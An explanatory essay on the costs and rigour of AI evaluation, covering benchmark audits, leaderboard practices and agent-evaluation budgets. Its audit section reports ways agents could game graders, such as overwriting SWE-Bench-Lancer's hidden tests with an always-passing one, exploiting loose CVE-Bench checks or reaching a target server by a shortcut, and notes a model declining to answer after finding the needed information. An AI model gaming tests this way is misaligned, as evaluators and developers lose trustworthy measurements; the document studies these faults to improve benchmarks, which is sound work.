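# Whether rigorous AI evaluation research is feasible without lab-scale resources

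## What rigorous evaluation requires and why it was thought cheap

An AI evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Developers evaluate their models before release, and government institutes, nonprofits and university groups also evaluate them, some before release and some after. The results can trigger if-then commitments, in which a developer agrees to take some action, such as pausing training or improving security, if its systems reach a stated level of ability. These commitments depend on accurate tests, as the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving points out at the start of its 2025 call for research proposals, *Capability evaluations are not on track*.

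Evaluation also has a reputation as the part of AI safety work that a small group can do, because it seems to need ideas more than computing power. That reputation is more accurate for some kinds of tests than for others.

### A hundred questions, then a hundred tasks

Suppose a researcher wants to measure a language model's knowledge of chemistry. She writes 100 questions with an answer key. This is a small benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. She sends the questions to the model through an API, the provider's paid interface for outside users, and a short script scores the replies. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text that is usually a short word or part of a longer one. If each question is 200 tokens and each reply is 500, the whole test uses 20,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens.

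Prices differ widely between models. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation costs, lists $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, compared with $0.10 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Neither model is current, but their prices illustrate the range. The chemistry test costs about $4 to run on Claude Opus 4.1 and about two cents on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

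Now suppose she wants to know whether the model can do some of a chemist's computing work, such as opening a folder of messy instrument data, writing the analysis code, finding the faulty reading and producing a correct table. The model has to work as an agent, taking many steps and using tools such as a browser or a command line. It needs a scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools, manages its context and turns its output into actions. A rollout is one complete attempt by an agent at a task.

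Agent tasks cost more because the scaffold normally sends the model the full record of its work at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, 500 of them written by the model, then over a 50-step rollout the model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step and 100,000 at the last, for a total of 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million tokens. In general, a rollout of *n* steps that each add *c* tokens takes roughly *cn*²/2 tokens of input, so a task twice as long costs about four times as much. At the higher of the two prices, one rollout costs $40 and a hundred tasks cost about $4,000, a thousand times the price of the hundred questions. The real cost may be much lower, because providers discount text that a scaffold resends unchanged and a good scaffold trims the record. Still, published agent benchmarks do cost thousands of dollars for a single pass with an expensive model.

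The agent test adds engineering work as well as expense. Each task needs a computer environment that resets between rollouts and a grader that can recognise a correct table in any form. If a tool call times out, the run counts as a failure, and someone has to read the logs to learn whether the model or the surrounding software was at fault. The score also depends on more than the model, since another scaffold or a larger token budget might have changed it. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* in September 2026 that widening a test from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds more sources of variance each time, and that researchers have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest case well.

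### The case for evaluation as work for small groups

The argument that small groups can do rigorous evaluation starts from how much more it costs to train a model. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) puts the computing cost of Google's Gemini Ultra, a leading model of 2023, at almost $200 million. It also reports that academics who have any computing hardware typically have between one and eight GPUs, the chips on which such models run. By 2025 a frontier training run needed more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. No university can compete at that scale, but an evaluator doesn't have to, because the developer has already paid for the training and she pays only to use the model. Even the $4,000 agent test costs about one fifty-thousandth of what Google spent on computing for Gemini Ultra.

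She also doesn't need secret data such as the company's code or training text, because she writes her own questions and the API returns the answers. The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part 3* credits academic researchers with MMMU, GPQA and SWE-bench, three of the most widely used benchmarks.

Several researchers have recommended this kind of work to people without large budgets. In *Choose Your Weapon*, a survival guide for AI academics, Togelius and Yannakakis (2023) suggested "analysis instead of synthesis", which means studying models that others have trained and published, or acting as a critic who keeps finding ways to break them. The guide treats $50,000 of rented computing as very little for anyone who hopes to train a large model. The same amount would pay for about 12,000 runs of the hundred questions, or a dozen runs of the hundred agent tasks. Percy Liang, who directs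 Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, told the podcast No Priors in 2023 that he tells his students to use academia's competitive advantage. He said this advantage now lies largely in understanding models, since companies with data and computing power can make them work by other means.

Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, and his colleagues wrote in *A Starter Guide For Evals* (2024) that evaluation requires less background knowledge than many other fields, so newcomers can contribute early. They advised newcomers to pick a quantity, measure it and iterate. In the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, drafted in 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued that most of the intellectual difficulty of making a benchmark is finding an idea that will work as one. They called data collection "mostly grunt work" and wrote that a designer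 who expects to spend millions of dollars should probably search the internet harder first.

Rigorous evaluation also requires independence, because a company that tests its own product has an interest in the result. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) calls the scrutiny of large models plausibly well-suited to academia, because academics work at arm's length from the developers and have more reason to publish unflattering findings. It also offers some evidence on openness. In a sample of 94 papers that presented new models at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, 81% of all-academic teams released their code, and a regression estimated the rate for all-industry teams to be about 32 percentage points lower. These teams were building models, so the finding applies to evaluators only by analogy. Kapoor, Kshirsagar and Narayanan (2021) had already urged the American government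 to fund research infrastructure for independent tests of companies' performance claims, which suggests that they expected independent testing to cost money.

These writers claim less than evaluation's reputation for being cheap suggests. Togelius and Yannakakis were writing about publicly available models. Hobbhahn's guide says that getting started is easy, but lists prompting, fine-tuning, scaffold-building and general software engineering among the skills that help. Hendrycks and Woodside's advice suits the hundred questions far better than the hundred tasks. Three years later, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was asking applicants for agent tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or more, and few such tasks can be found on the internet. Its *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million to academics, nonprofits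 and independent researchers. The funder thought outsiders could do the work, but expected it to cost far more than $4.

Evaluators with little money also face a timing problem. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) reports that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, while a thorough evaluation of the newest abilities costs millions of dollars annually. These evaluators can therefore afford to measure almost any ability if they wait, but by then many other people can afford to use it. Testers told Axios that developers now sometimes give them days with an unreleased model where they once had weeks, and the same article describes security benchmarks as increasingly too expensive to build (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

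### Four marks of rigour

To be useful, a cheap test must first be valid, meaning that it measures what it claims to measure. Coefficient Giving says that high scores should go with strong performance in the real domain, and low scores with poor performance. The chemistry questions fail this requirement if they and their answers were in the model's training text, or if the right option is usually the longest. Even sound questions may not support the conclusion that someone draws from them. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations* separates tests of a model's outputs from tests of its effects on people, since a model may state a dangerous fact without helping a malicious user. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, find that the static benchmarks in common use have trouble with validity, and Kapoor, in *Developing rigorous AI evaluation for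 trustworthy science and policy*, says that benchmarks reward shortcuts over genuine capabilities. Fixing these problems takes thought and subject knowledge more than computing, so the case for small groups is strongest here.

A rigorous result must also be reliable, meaning that the score or ranking would come out much the same under new runs, tasks or scaffolds. If the model answers 70 of the 100 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 61% to 79%. That is too wide to rank most rival models. Hendrycks and Woodside want a benchmark large enough to detect an improvement of 1%, which in practice means at least a few thousand items. Five thousand chemistry questions would cost only about $200 on the expensive model, but five thousand agent tasks at $40 each would cost $200,000, and someone would have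 to write them first.

Repeating the same tasks is the obvious way round that, but it does a different job. With *n* tasks and *k* rollouts of each, the variance of the average score is roughly

σ²(tasks)/*n* + σ²(runs)/(*nk*)

where the first term comes from the luck of which tasks the designer happened to choose and the second from the agent's own inconsistency. Repeats shrink only the second term. New tasks shrink both, at the price of expert labour. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent succeeds every time or only now and then has no choice but to repeat, and eight rollouts of each task turn the $4,000 test into a $32,000 one.

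The evaluator must also give the model a fair chance to show its ability. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do, through better prompts, better tools, a larger budget or fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on chosen examples). Under guidelines from METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, the score should represent the full capability that someone could plausibly reach by enhancing the model after its training. One reason is that people who might misuse the model may prompt, fine-tune or otherwise modify it themselves. METR has evaluators do this tuning on one set of tasks and take the score on another, so that they don't tune to the test. How much elicitation is enough depends on the conclusion, since one clean success shows that the model has an ability, but ruling the ability out requires a serious attempt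 that fails.

Finally, rigorous evaluation requires that other people can check the work. Coefficient Giving asks applicants to document the base model, the scaffold, the prompts and any other enhancement. It also asks them to keep a representative part of the test set private, so that the answers do not leak into the next model's training data. The second request makes checking harder, because outsiders cannot inspect the private questions. Companies' own reports often lack full documentation. NPR found that system cards, the documents that accompany new models, can give little detail behind their results.

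### Five resources

For evaluation, "lab-scale resources" can usefully be divided into five kinds: money for inference, engineering, human experts' time, permission to test, and access to model internals. A frontier developer has all five in-house. The cases below differ in how much of each resource they used and in what conclusions those resources could support. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues use related criteria, including expertise, security clearance, level of model access and cost, to decide which organisations should build which tests. They note that basic biology questions require far less skill and access than an attempt to draw out dangerous capabilities.

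Inference costs are the costs of running a model after it has been trained. They grow with the number of models tested, the length of the tasks and the number of repeats. Grants and free credits can cover these costs more easily than they can supply the other resources an evaluation needs.

Engineering is harder for a university to obtain. Togelius and Yannakakis, who warn against trying to train large models on campus, explain that doctoral students need first-author papers within a few years. A big software project occupies many people, but only one of them can be first author, and much of the work does not count as research. Agent evaluation needs the same kind of engineering as model training, but less of it.

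Human experts write the tasks, check the answer key and often take the test themselves. Their results form a human baseline, a measure of how well people do the same tasks or how long they take. Without one, a score of 40% is hard to interpret. If each of the hundred agent tasks took a specialist two eight-hour days at an assumed $100 an hour, one human attempt at each would cost $160,000, forty times the bill for the model. Hendrycks and Woodside add that academics who collect human judgements need approval from an ethics board.

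Permission means the right to run the test. Nobody objects to the chemistry questions, but testing whether a model will help break into a computer may breach the provider's rules. Testing a model before release requires the developer to agree and allow enough time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice.

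Access to a model's internals matters because an API gives evaluators only black-box access, meaning they see only what the model writes. White-box access lets them inspect or alter the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Thurnherr and colleagues consider some risks, such as deception, hard to assess without methods that examine the model's internals. They also argue that evaluators need to be able to fine-tune a model if its users will be able to. A group with enough hardware already has white-box access to any open-weight model, since anyone can download the weights, but only the developer can grant such access to a closed model.

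## Audits of existing benchmarks by small teams

A group with little money can avoid most of these costs by auditing an existing benchmark. Such audits are the best evidence that evaluation depends more on ideas than on computing power. The tasks, answer key and grading code already exist, and the makers have often published all three. The auditor only has to find out whether a high score requires the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure.

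### An agent that does nothing

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited tests of AI agents. They started from 17 benchmarks that leading developers had used to present their models or that had won awards at academic conferences. They then wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, about forty yes-or-no checks based on known faults in these tests, methods from software testing, and their own experience building benchmarks. They applied it to ten of the 17 benchmarks, all open-source, and gave one point for each check satisfied. Where they found a fault, they designed an experiment to measure how far it distorted the benchmark's scores.

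Most of the checks test for task validity or outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means that the grader records a success if and only if the agent solved the task. The remaining checks cover reporting, such as whether the benchmark's developers give confidence intervals. Of the ten benchmarks, seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

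Their best-known finding concerns τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket, apply the airline's rules and refuse if the ticket is non-refundable. The original grader compared the final state of the airline's database with the state that correct handling would have produced. For some tasks, it also searched the agent's replies for a required piece of text.

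When the correct response is a refusal, the database should stay unchanged. Many of these tasks also didn't require the reply to contain any specific text, so an agent that returned an empty reply and stopped passed them. That agent scored 6% on the retail tasks and 38% on the airline tasks, where an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 35%.

The 38% is like the score from guessing on a multiple-choice exam. Readers know to expect 25% from guessing among four options, but nobody had told τ-bench's users what an empty reply would score. If GPT-4o scored below 38%, it must have failed some tasks that it would have passed by leaving the database alone, so it probably made changes that it should have refused to make.

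Repeating the test would not have exposed the fault, because the do-nothing agent passes the same tasks every time. It still scores 38% on a measure that counts only tasks solved on every one of several attempts. A second trivial agent, which printed the whole database in its reply, did slightly better. It scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks because the grader accepted the required text wherever it appeared. Neither agent needs a language model, so running them uses no tokens. Even so, of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, came with a comparable baseline, the score of a plain search engine.

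Zhu and colleagues found other faults by reading code. SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming work, kept its grading tests in a password-protected ZIP file on a disk that the agent could reach. Listing or overwriting the files in such an archive doesn't require the password, so an agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work. KernelBench, which tests code written for GPUs, ran each program on random numbers but never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory. The auditors used OpenAI's o3-mini to write harsher tests, checked them by hand and ran them on programs that another team had published. They found that the original grading had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

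Some faults lowered scores. OSWorld, which tests computer use, relied on live websites for some tasks, and 13 of its 46 tasks for the Chrome browser broke when those sites changed. This understated one leading open-source agent's performance on the Chrome tasks by 28 points.

The case studies used only one server processor with 128 GB of memory and, for some experiments, a single H100 GPU. CloudLab, a shared computing facility for researchers, supplied computing, and Open Philanthropy paid for part of the research. The project drew on a lot of expertise, however. Its 25 authors, including Percy Liang, came from 11 institutions, among them Amazon and the British government's AI institute. A smaller team could reproduce the do-nothing agent in an afternoon, but might not have known to try it.

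That experience helped when the team audited CVE-Bench, a security benchmark that some of its members had built, and found two faults that the builders had missed while designing it. The grader gave credit for one kind of database attack whenever the command SLEEP appeared in a log, even if the database had not executed it, which inflated scores by 32.5 points. The team also became suspicious when agents kept succeeding at another attack, and found that the agents could reach the target server by a shortcut.

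The checklist still leaves room for judgement. The team presents the do-nothing agent as a failure of task validity in its introduction, but its score sheet gives τ-bench full marks for task validity and deducts the points under outcome validity. The experiments are stronger evidence than the checklist scores because anyone can run an agent that returns an empty reply and see whether it passes.

### Who could have written *The Leaderboard Illusion*

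Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now simply Arena, ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for rating chess players and other competitors, in which model *i* beats model *j* with probability

1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

where β is a model's strength. The site converts these strengths into the scores on its leaderboard.

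*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that LMArena's practices favoured a few large companies. These companies could privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best. The audit identified 27 such versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. It also estimated that Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models received 29.7% between them, or about 0.36% each. These shares matter because a company that serves its model to LMArena through its own API receives users' prompts and can train on them.

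Singh and colleagues report analysing about 2 million votes, most of which came from public datasets and contained no prompts. Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances* puts the number at more than 2.8 million.

This was not quite outsider work, because eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs. The others were at universities and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Cohere builds language models that compete on the same leaderboard, which the authors disclosed. They said they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few votes. LMArena had also given Cohere records of 43,729 votes involving Cohere's models, with the full conversations, under a policy that lets developers request 20% of the data on their own models.

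The study's findings needed different kinds of access:

| Finding | Evidence | Who could have obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of data by company | 14,300 records from past leaderboards | Anyone, since LMArena publishes them |
| 27 private versions from Meta | 5,864 votes collected by a script that asked each model who had made it | Anyone able to write the script |
| Users often repeat earlier prompts | 197,217 conversations sent to Cohere's API | A company with models on the site |
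| Identical models get different scores | Two copies of one Cohere model, submitted in private | A company that LMArena allowed to test in private |
| Training on the site's data raises scores on a related test | A Cohere model and a partly proprietary training set | A university could try a version with an open-weight model and the public data |

The two accusations that drew the most attention rested on evidence that a graduate student could have collected. The script gathered only about 150 votes a day between January and March 2025. Its evidence on private models was approximate because it depended on each model's output naming its maker correctly, and the researchers could not identify 14 of the private models they encountered. Cohere's position mattered more for showing how much the practices affected scores.

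The study's evidence on that question is weaker. A model's score depends partly on which users happen to vote on it, so a company that submits many copies and keeps the highest score will tend to overstate the model's strength. Cohere submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, implying a standard error of roughly 10. With a standard error of that size, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average.

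The authors' simulation produced a much larger effect, but their paper gives its size inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. A technical rebuttal, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that the simulation simply drew scores from a bell curve, so the result depended on the width the authors chose for the curve. The rebuttal's simulation of identical submissions found negligible differences after 50 versions.

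Much of this disagreement comes from treating two situations as one. If the versions are identical, the winner's advantage is luck and fades as new votes arrive. If they differ in quality, the company has used visitors' votes to find its best model, and the higher score reflects a real difference. Cohere also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. A company that can test 27 versions still has an advantage over one that submits a single model, even though its score may be accurate.

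LMArena argued in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in. It also denied treating developers unfairly. In a statement quoted by Live Science, it said that it had always tried to honour testing requests and that some companies chose to submit more models. It added that it published only the score of the model a company released. The programmer Simon Willison found this disappointing because it did not address companies that test dozens of versions and release the one that scores highest.

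LMArena did not deny that private testing took place. It promised to state in its policy that every developer may test several versions, and to mark which models it had retired. If a company tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena would label the released model's score provisional until the model had received another 2,000 votes. By September 2025, LMArena was also recording changes to its ranking method in a public log. The audit led to better disclosure, though its estimate of the harm was still disputed.

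### Audits that needed specialists

Other faults are visible only to someone who can solve the task. In SWE-bench, a model must write a fix for a real bug reported in an open-source Python project. One set of tests then checks that the bug is gone, and another checks that everything else still works. In 2024 OpenAI had experienced software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

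OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a second audit in 2026, which found faults that the reviews had missed. It covered 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem independently, and another team checked any fault they reported. The auditors found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the cases, the tests accepted only a particular implementation and rejected other fixes that worked.

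The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI examined, which were ones its model had difficulty solving. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. The true share is probably higher, since examining only hard problems is a poor way to find tests that are too easy to pass. Earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite found that wrong fixes could pass the tests for about 5% of the 500 problems.

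The second audit also shows what a checklist can miss. Zhu's team had given SWE-bench Verified all ten points for task validity, reasoning that an agent must be able to solve each problem because it came from a real bug with a real fix. But even when a fix exists, the bug report can lack the information someone else would need to write one that passes the tests. An engineer has to read the report, the code and the tests together to tell whether it does.

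At one hour per review and the $100 an hour assumed earlier for a specialist, the 2026 audit's minimum of 828 reviews would have cost about $83,000, and the 2024 reviews about $510,000. To find the 138 problems, OpenAI also had to run its model 64 times on what was presumably the full set of 500, or 32,000 rollouts, which a university would have had to buy at API prices.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It later audited that benchmark too, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

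Auditing a mathematics benchmark can require even scarcer experts. FrontierMath is a set of original, mostly unpublished problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch thought most of the flags were correct but held back new scores until people had finished checking the flagged problems.

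Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a new version of the benchmark, released on 12 June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the corrections but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. The old version was therefore more reliable for ranking models than for measuring their mathematical ability.

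If one mathematician spent four hours on each of the 350 problems at the same assumed rate, reviewing the full set once would cost $140,000. An auditor who suspects an error has to work through the problem, which may take longer than checking a written solution. Mathematicians who can work through research-level problems are also hard to hire at any price.

### Why some audits cost so much more

A fault in shared code can affect many tasks at once. For example, τ-bench's grader accepts an unchanged database, and anyone who notices this while reading the code has found the problem with 38% of the airline tasks. The effort needed to find such a fault depends on how complicated the code is and hardly at all on the number of tasks. The number of tasks also matters little for faults that show up in agents' logs or published results, because a script can often search thousands of records.

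A faulty question has to be found separately from every other faulty question. The cost of a full review is roughly

tasks × reviewers per task × hours per review × hourly pay

and each of these terms tends to grow as benchmarks become harder. A difficult task takes longer to check, fewer people are qualified to check it, and they disagree more often, so the auditor needs more of them.

A small team can estimate how many of a benchmark's tasks are broken without reviewing them all. Suppose it draws 50 tasks at random from a benchmark of 500 and pays two engineers to each spend an hour on every sampled task. At $100 an hour, this costs $10,000. If 15 of the 50 are broken, the team can estimate that 30% of the whole benchmark is broken, with a 95% interval from about 17% to 43%. That is enough to warn people against trusting the benchmark, although most of the broken tasks would remain unidentified.

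Correcting the scores is harder than estimating the error rate. Zhu and colleagues offer a formula for this in an example based on BIRD, a test of writing database queries. If a share *e* of the reference answers is wrong and a model's reported score is *p*, they estimate its true score as

*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

In their example, 11.65% of the reference answers in a sample of 500 are wrong, and a reported score of 70% would become about 65%. The formula assumes that when a reference answer is wrong, the grader rejects every correct answer and accepts every incorrect one. In practice, an incorrect answer will rarely match an incorrect reference answer. If the grader rejects every answer to the faulty questions, the true score is *p*/(1 − *e*), or about 79%. The same error rate can therefore make a score too high or too low, and an auditor has to examine the faulty questions to know which.

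AI models are reducing the labor these audits require. They helped Zhu's team write tests for KernelBench and helped Epoch find suspect problems in FrontierMath. In both cases, people still checked the models' output, but they could concentrate on the most likely faults. This makes item-by-item audits more practical for small groups, provided the models do not miss the errors they would make themselves.

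The remaining obstacle is getting permission to see a benchmark's problems. Zhu and colleagues included FrontierMath in their initial survey of 17 benchmarks, but they chose the ten for close study from those that were open-source, which excluded it. Epoch keeps FrontierMath's problems private, so even an outside team with enough mathematicians and money would have needed its agreement to check any of them.

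## What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost to run

Audits are cheap partly because someone else has already paid to run the models. For AI agents, the best public record of that cost comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led by researchers at Princeton University. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reports 21,730 rollouts across nine models and nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000.

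### Nine models on nine benchmarks

The team wanted to compare agents under the same conditions, which was rarely possible with published results. Four or more of these models had been tested with the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

The benchmarks cover web navigation, programming, scientific research and customer service. GAIA contains questions that require web searches and reasoning, Online Mind2Web contains tasks on live websites, and CORE-Bench Hard requires agents to reproduce the results of published papers. The team also used the airline tasks from τ-bench and 50 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The models ranged in price from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Claude Opus 4.1. The team ran some models at two levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model writes while working towards an answer.

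On several benchmarks, the team also compared two scaffolds, usually one built for that benchmark and a general one. A configuration is a combination of a model, a reasoning setting and a scaffold, and a run tests one configuration on one benchmark.

The $40,000 works out at about $1.84 per rollout. It covers computing but not the labour of the paper's 31 authors. Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and two Princeton programmes funded the work, and OpenAI donated API credits. Larger runs also needed special approval, because Anthropic's default spending limit was $5,000 a month even for its highest tier of customers.

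### How the bill adds up

The cost of an agent evaluation is

tasks × repeats × configurations × tokens per rollout × price per token

Written tokens cost more than read ones, so the last two factors need working out separately for each. As with the chemistry agent earlier, the scaffold resends the whole record at every step, but an exact count also includes the opening instructions. If a rollout starts with *s* tokens of instructions and each of its *n* steps adds *a* tokens to the record, the number of tokens the model reads is

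*ns* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2

The second term contains *n*², so it soon dominates the bill for a long task.

An example rollout starts with 2,000 tokens and adds 1,000 per step, of which the model writes 400 and its tools return 600. The provider charges $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written.

| | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 1,325,000 | 5,150,000 |
| Tokens written | 20,000 | 40,000 |
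| Cost of reading | $5.30 | $20.60 |
| Cost of writing | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| Total without caching | $5.70 | $21.40 |
| Total if reread tokens cost a tenth as much | $1.11 | $3.22 |

Doubling the number of steps makes the rollout 3.75 times as expensive. Over 100 steps, the model receives 101,000 different tokens but reads each one about 51 times on average. Reading accounts for over 90% of the cost in both cases, even though a written token costs five times as much as a read one.

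Caching reduces the cost of rereading because the provider stores its processing of the earlier text and charges less when the scaffold sends the same text again. The last row of the table assumes a 90% discount, which cuts the bill by about 80% for 50 steps and 85% for 100. Going from 50 to 100 steps still multiplies the cost by 2.9, because caching shrinks the *n*² term but doesn't remove it. If the scaffold shortens or rewrites the record halfway through, the provider has to process everything after the change again, without the discount. Storage fees, or a cache that expires during a slow task, would also reduce the saving.

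The leaderboard's costs don't account for caching. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that one of their scaffolds, SWE-Agent, used caching, but they counted its tokens at full price. The project therefore paid less for some runs than the leaderboard lists.

The number of tokens also depends heavily on the model. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* gives 2025 figures for Artificial Analysis, which tracks the performance and cost of models. On seven popular benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-4o produced about 5.5 million tokens and cost $109 to test. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, produced more than 44 million tokens and cost $2,767. That is eight times as many tokens at 25 times the cost, because o1's price per token was also higher. Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 testing 12 reasoning models and $2,400 testing more than 80 others.

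### From 12 cents to $2,829

Costs on the leaderboard vary greatly, even within one benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which studies how to rank agents with fewer tasks, lists the median and highest cost of a run. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives the lowest.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | 50 | $0.31 | $22 | $180 |
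| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | $2 | $66 | $510 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | $0.12 | $67 | $625 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | $4 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | $5 | $276 | $1,610 |
| GAIA | 165 | $7.80 | $140 | $2,829 |

A university could afford most of these runs individually. Ndzomga puts the median cost of running one agent through the set at about $800. The most expensive runs are more of a problem because evaluators often need them to test the strongest models.

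More expensive runs did not reliably score higher. The $2,829 run used OpenAI's o3 with the team's general scaffold and answered 28.5% of the GAIA questions correctly. The same model with a scaffold called Open Deep Research cost $136 and scored 32.7%, according to the leaderboard's page on *o3 Medium (April 2025)*.

GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold completed 127 of the 300 Online Mind2Web tasks for $171. Claude Sonnet 4 with the BrowserUse scaffold completed 120 for $1,577, about nine times the price. The seven-task difference is too small to show that either agent is better, since its standard error is about 12 tasks if the two sets of results are independent.

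That pair differs in both model and scaffold, so we can't tell from it which of them raised the cost. The page on *Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025)* lists a run of the same model with SeeAct that cost $246 and completed 110 tasks. GPT-5 with BrowserUse cost $736 and completed 96. BrowserUse was therefore several times as expensive as SeeAct with either model. It did slightly better than SeeAct with Claude and much worse with GPT-5. A researcher who tests only one scaffold may therefore reach the wrong conclusion about which model is better at using websites.

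Kapoor and colleagues did not run the most expensive combinations. They estimated that testing Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web would cost about $20,000, half of what they spent on everything else, and used Sonnet 4 instead. That estimate is plausible for a set of four runs. Sonnet 4 cost $3,760 in total across two scaffolds and two reasoning settings, and Opus 4.1 cost five times as much per token, so the same token usage would have cost $18,800.

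### Why the leaderboard publishes costs

Several members of the team had already argued that a score means little unless you also know what it cost to achieve. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues retested three elaborate coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. These agents planned, debugged or reflected on their code before answering. The researchers compared them with much simpler methods, such as asking a model again up to five times if its program failed the problem's example tests.

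One of the simple methods also raised the model's temperature with each new attempt, which made its output more random. This method did about as well as the best of the elaborate agents. Two of those agents cost over 50% more, and the third cost over 50 times more.

The argument for measuring cost alongside accuracy applies even to people who don't care about money. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so anyone who can recognise a correct answer can raise the score by buying more attempts. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a new agent tops a leaderboard because its designers had a good idea or only because they paid for more computing.

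Dollars are an awkward unit for scientific comparisons because prices change. The price of o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release. The leaderboard therefore also publishes token counts, and the choice of unit affects the results. An agent is on the Pareto frontier if no other agent or mixture of agents achieves the same accuracy with fewer tokens or dollars. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when the team counted tokens, but for only one when it counted dollars. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models, was on the dollar frontier for seven of the nine benchmarks.

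According to the paper's abstract, higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but the figure in the results section includes ties: accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. If extra reasoning made no difference, chance would produce a similar result. The "high" setting for Anthropic's models also allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the comparison is little evidence of how a large token limit would affect accuracy.

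A low score can also come from the benchmark's instructions. The leaderboard's page on the *Browser Use* scaffold lists a $780 run of Claude Opus 4.1 that scored 13.75% on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks. With the same scaffold, o3 scored 38.8% for $15. AssistantBench includes an instruction not to guess, and Kapoor and colleagues found that Opus 4.1 sometimes declined to answer even after finding the information it needed.

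### Errors in the costs and the scores

In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) analyzed the project's public logs and found that the published costs of 70 of 134 runs were exactly double the true costs. A model call often passes through two layers of software. The logging tool recorded the call at each layer, and the leaderboard added both records. Because the costs of 46 other runs were correct, the error also distorted comparisons between agents.

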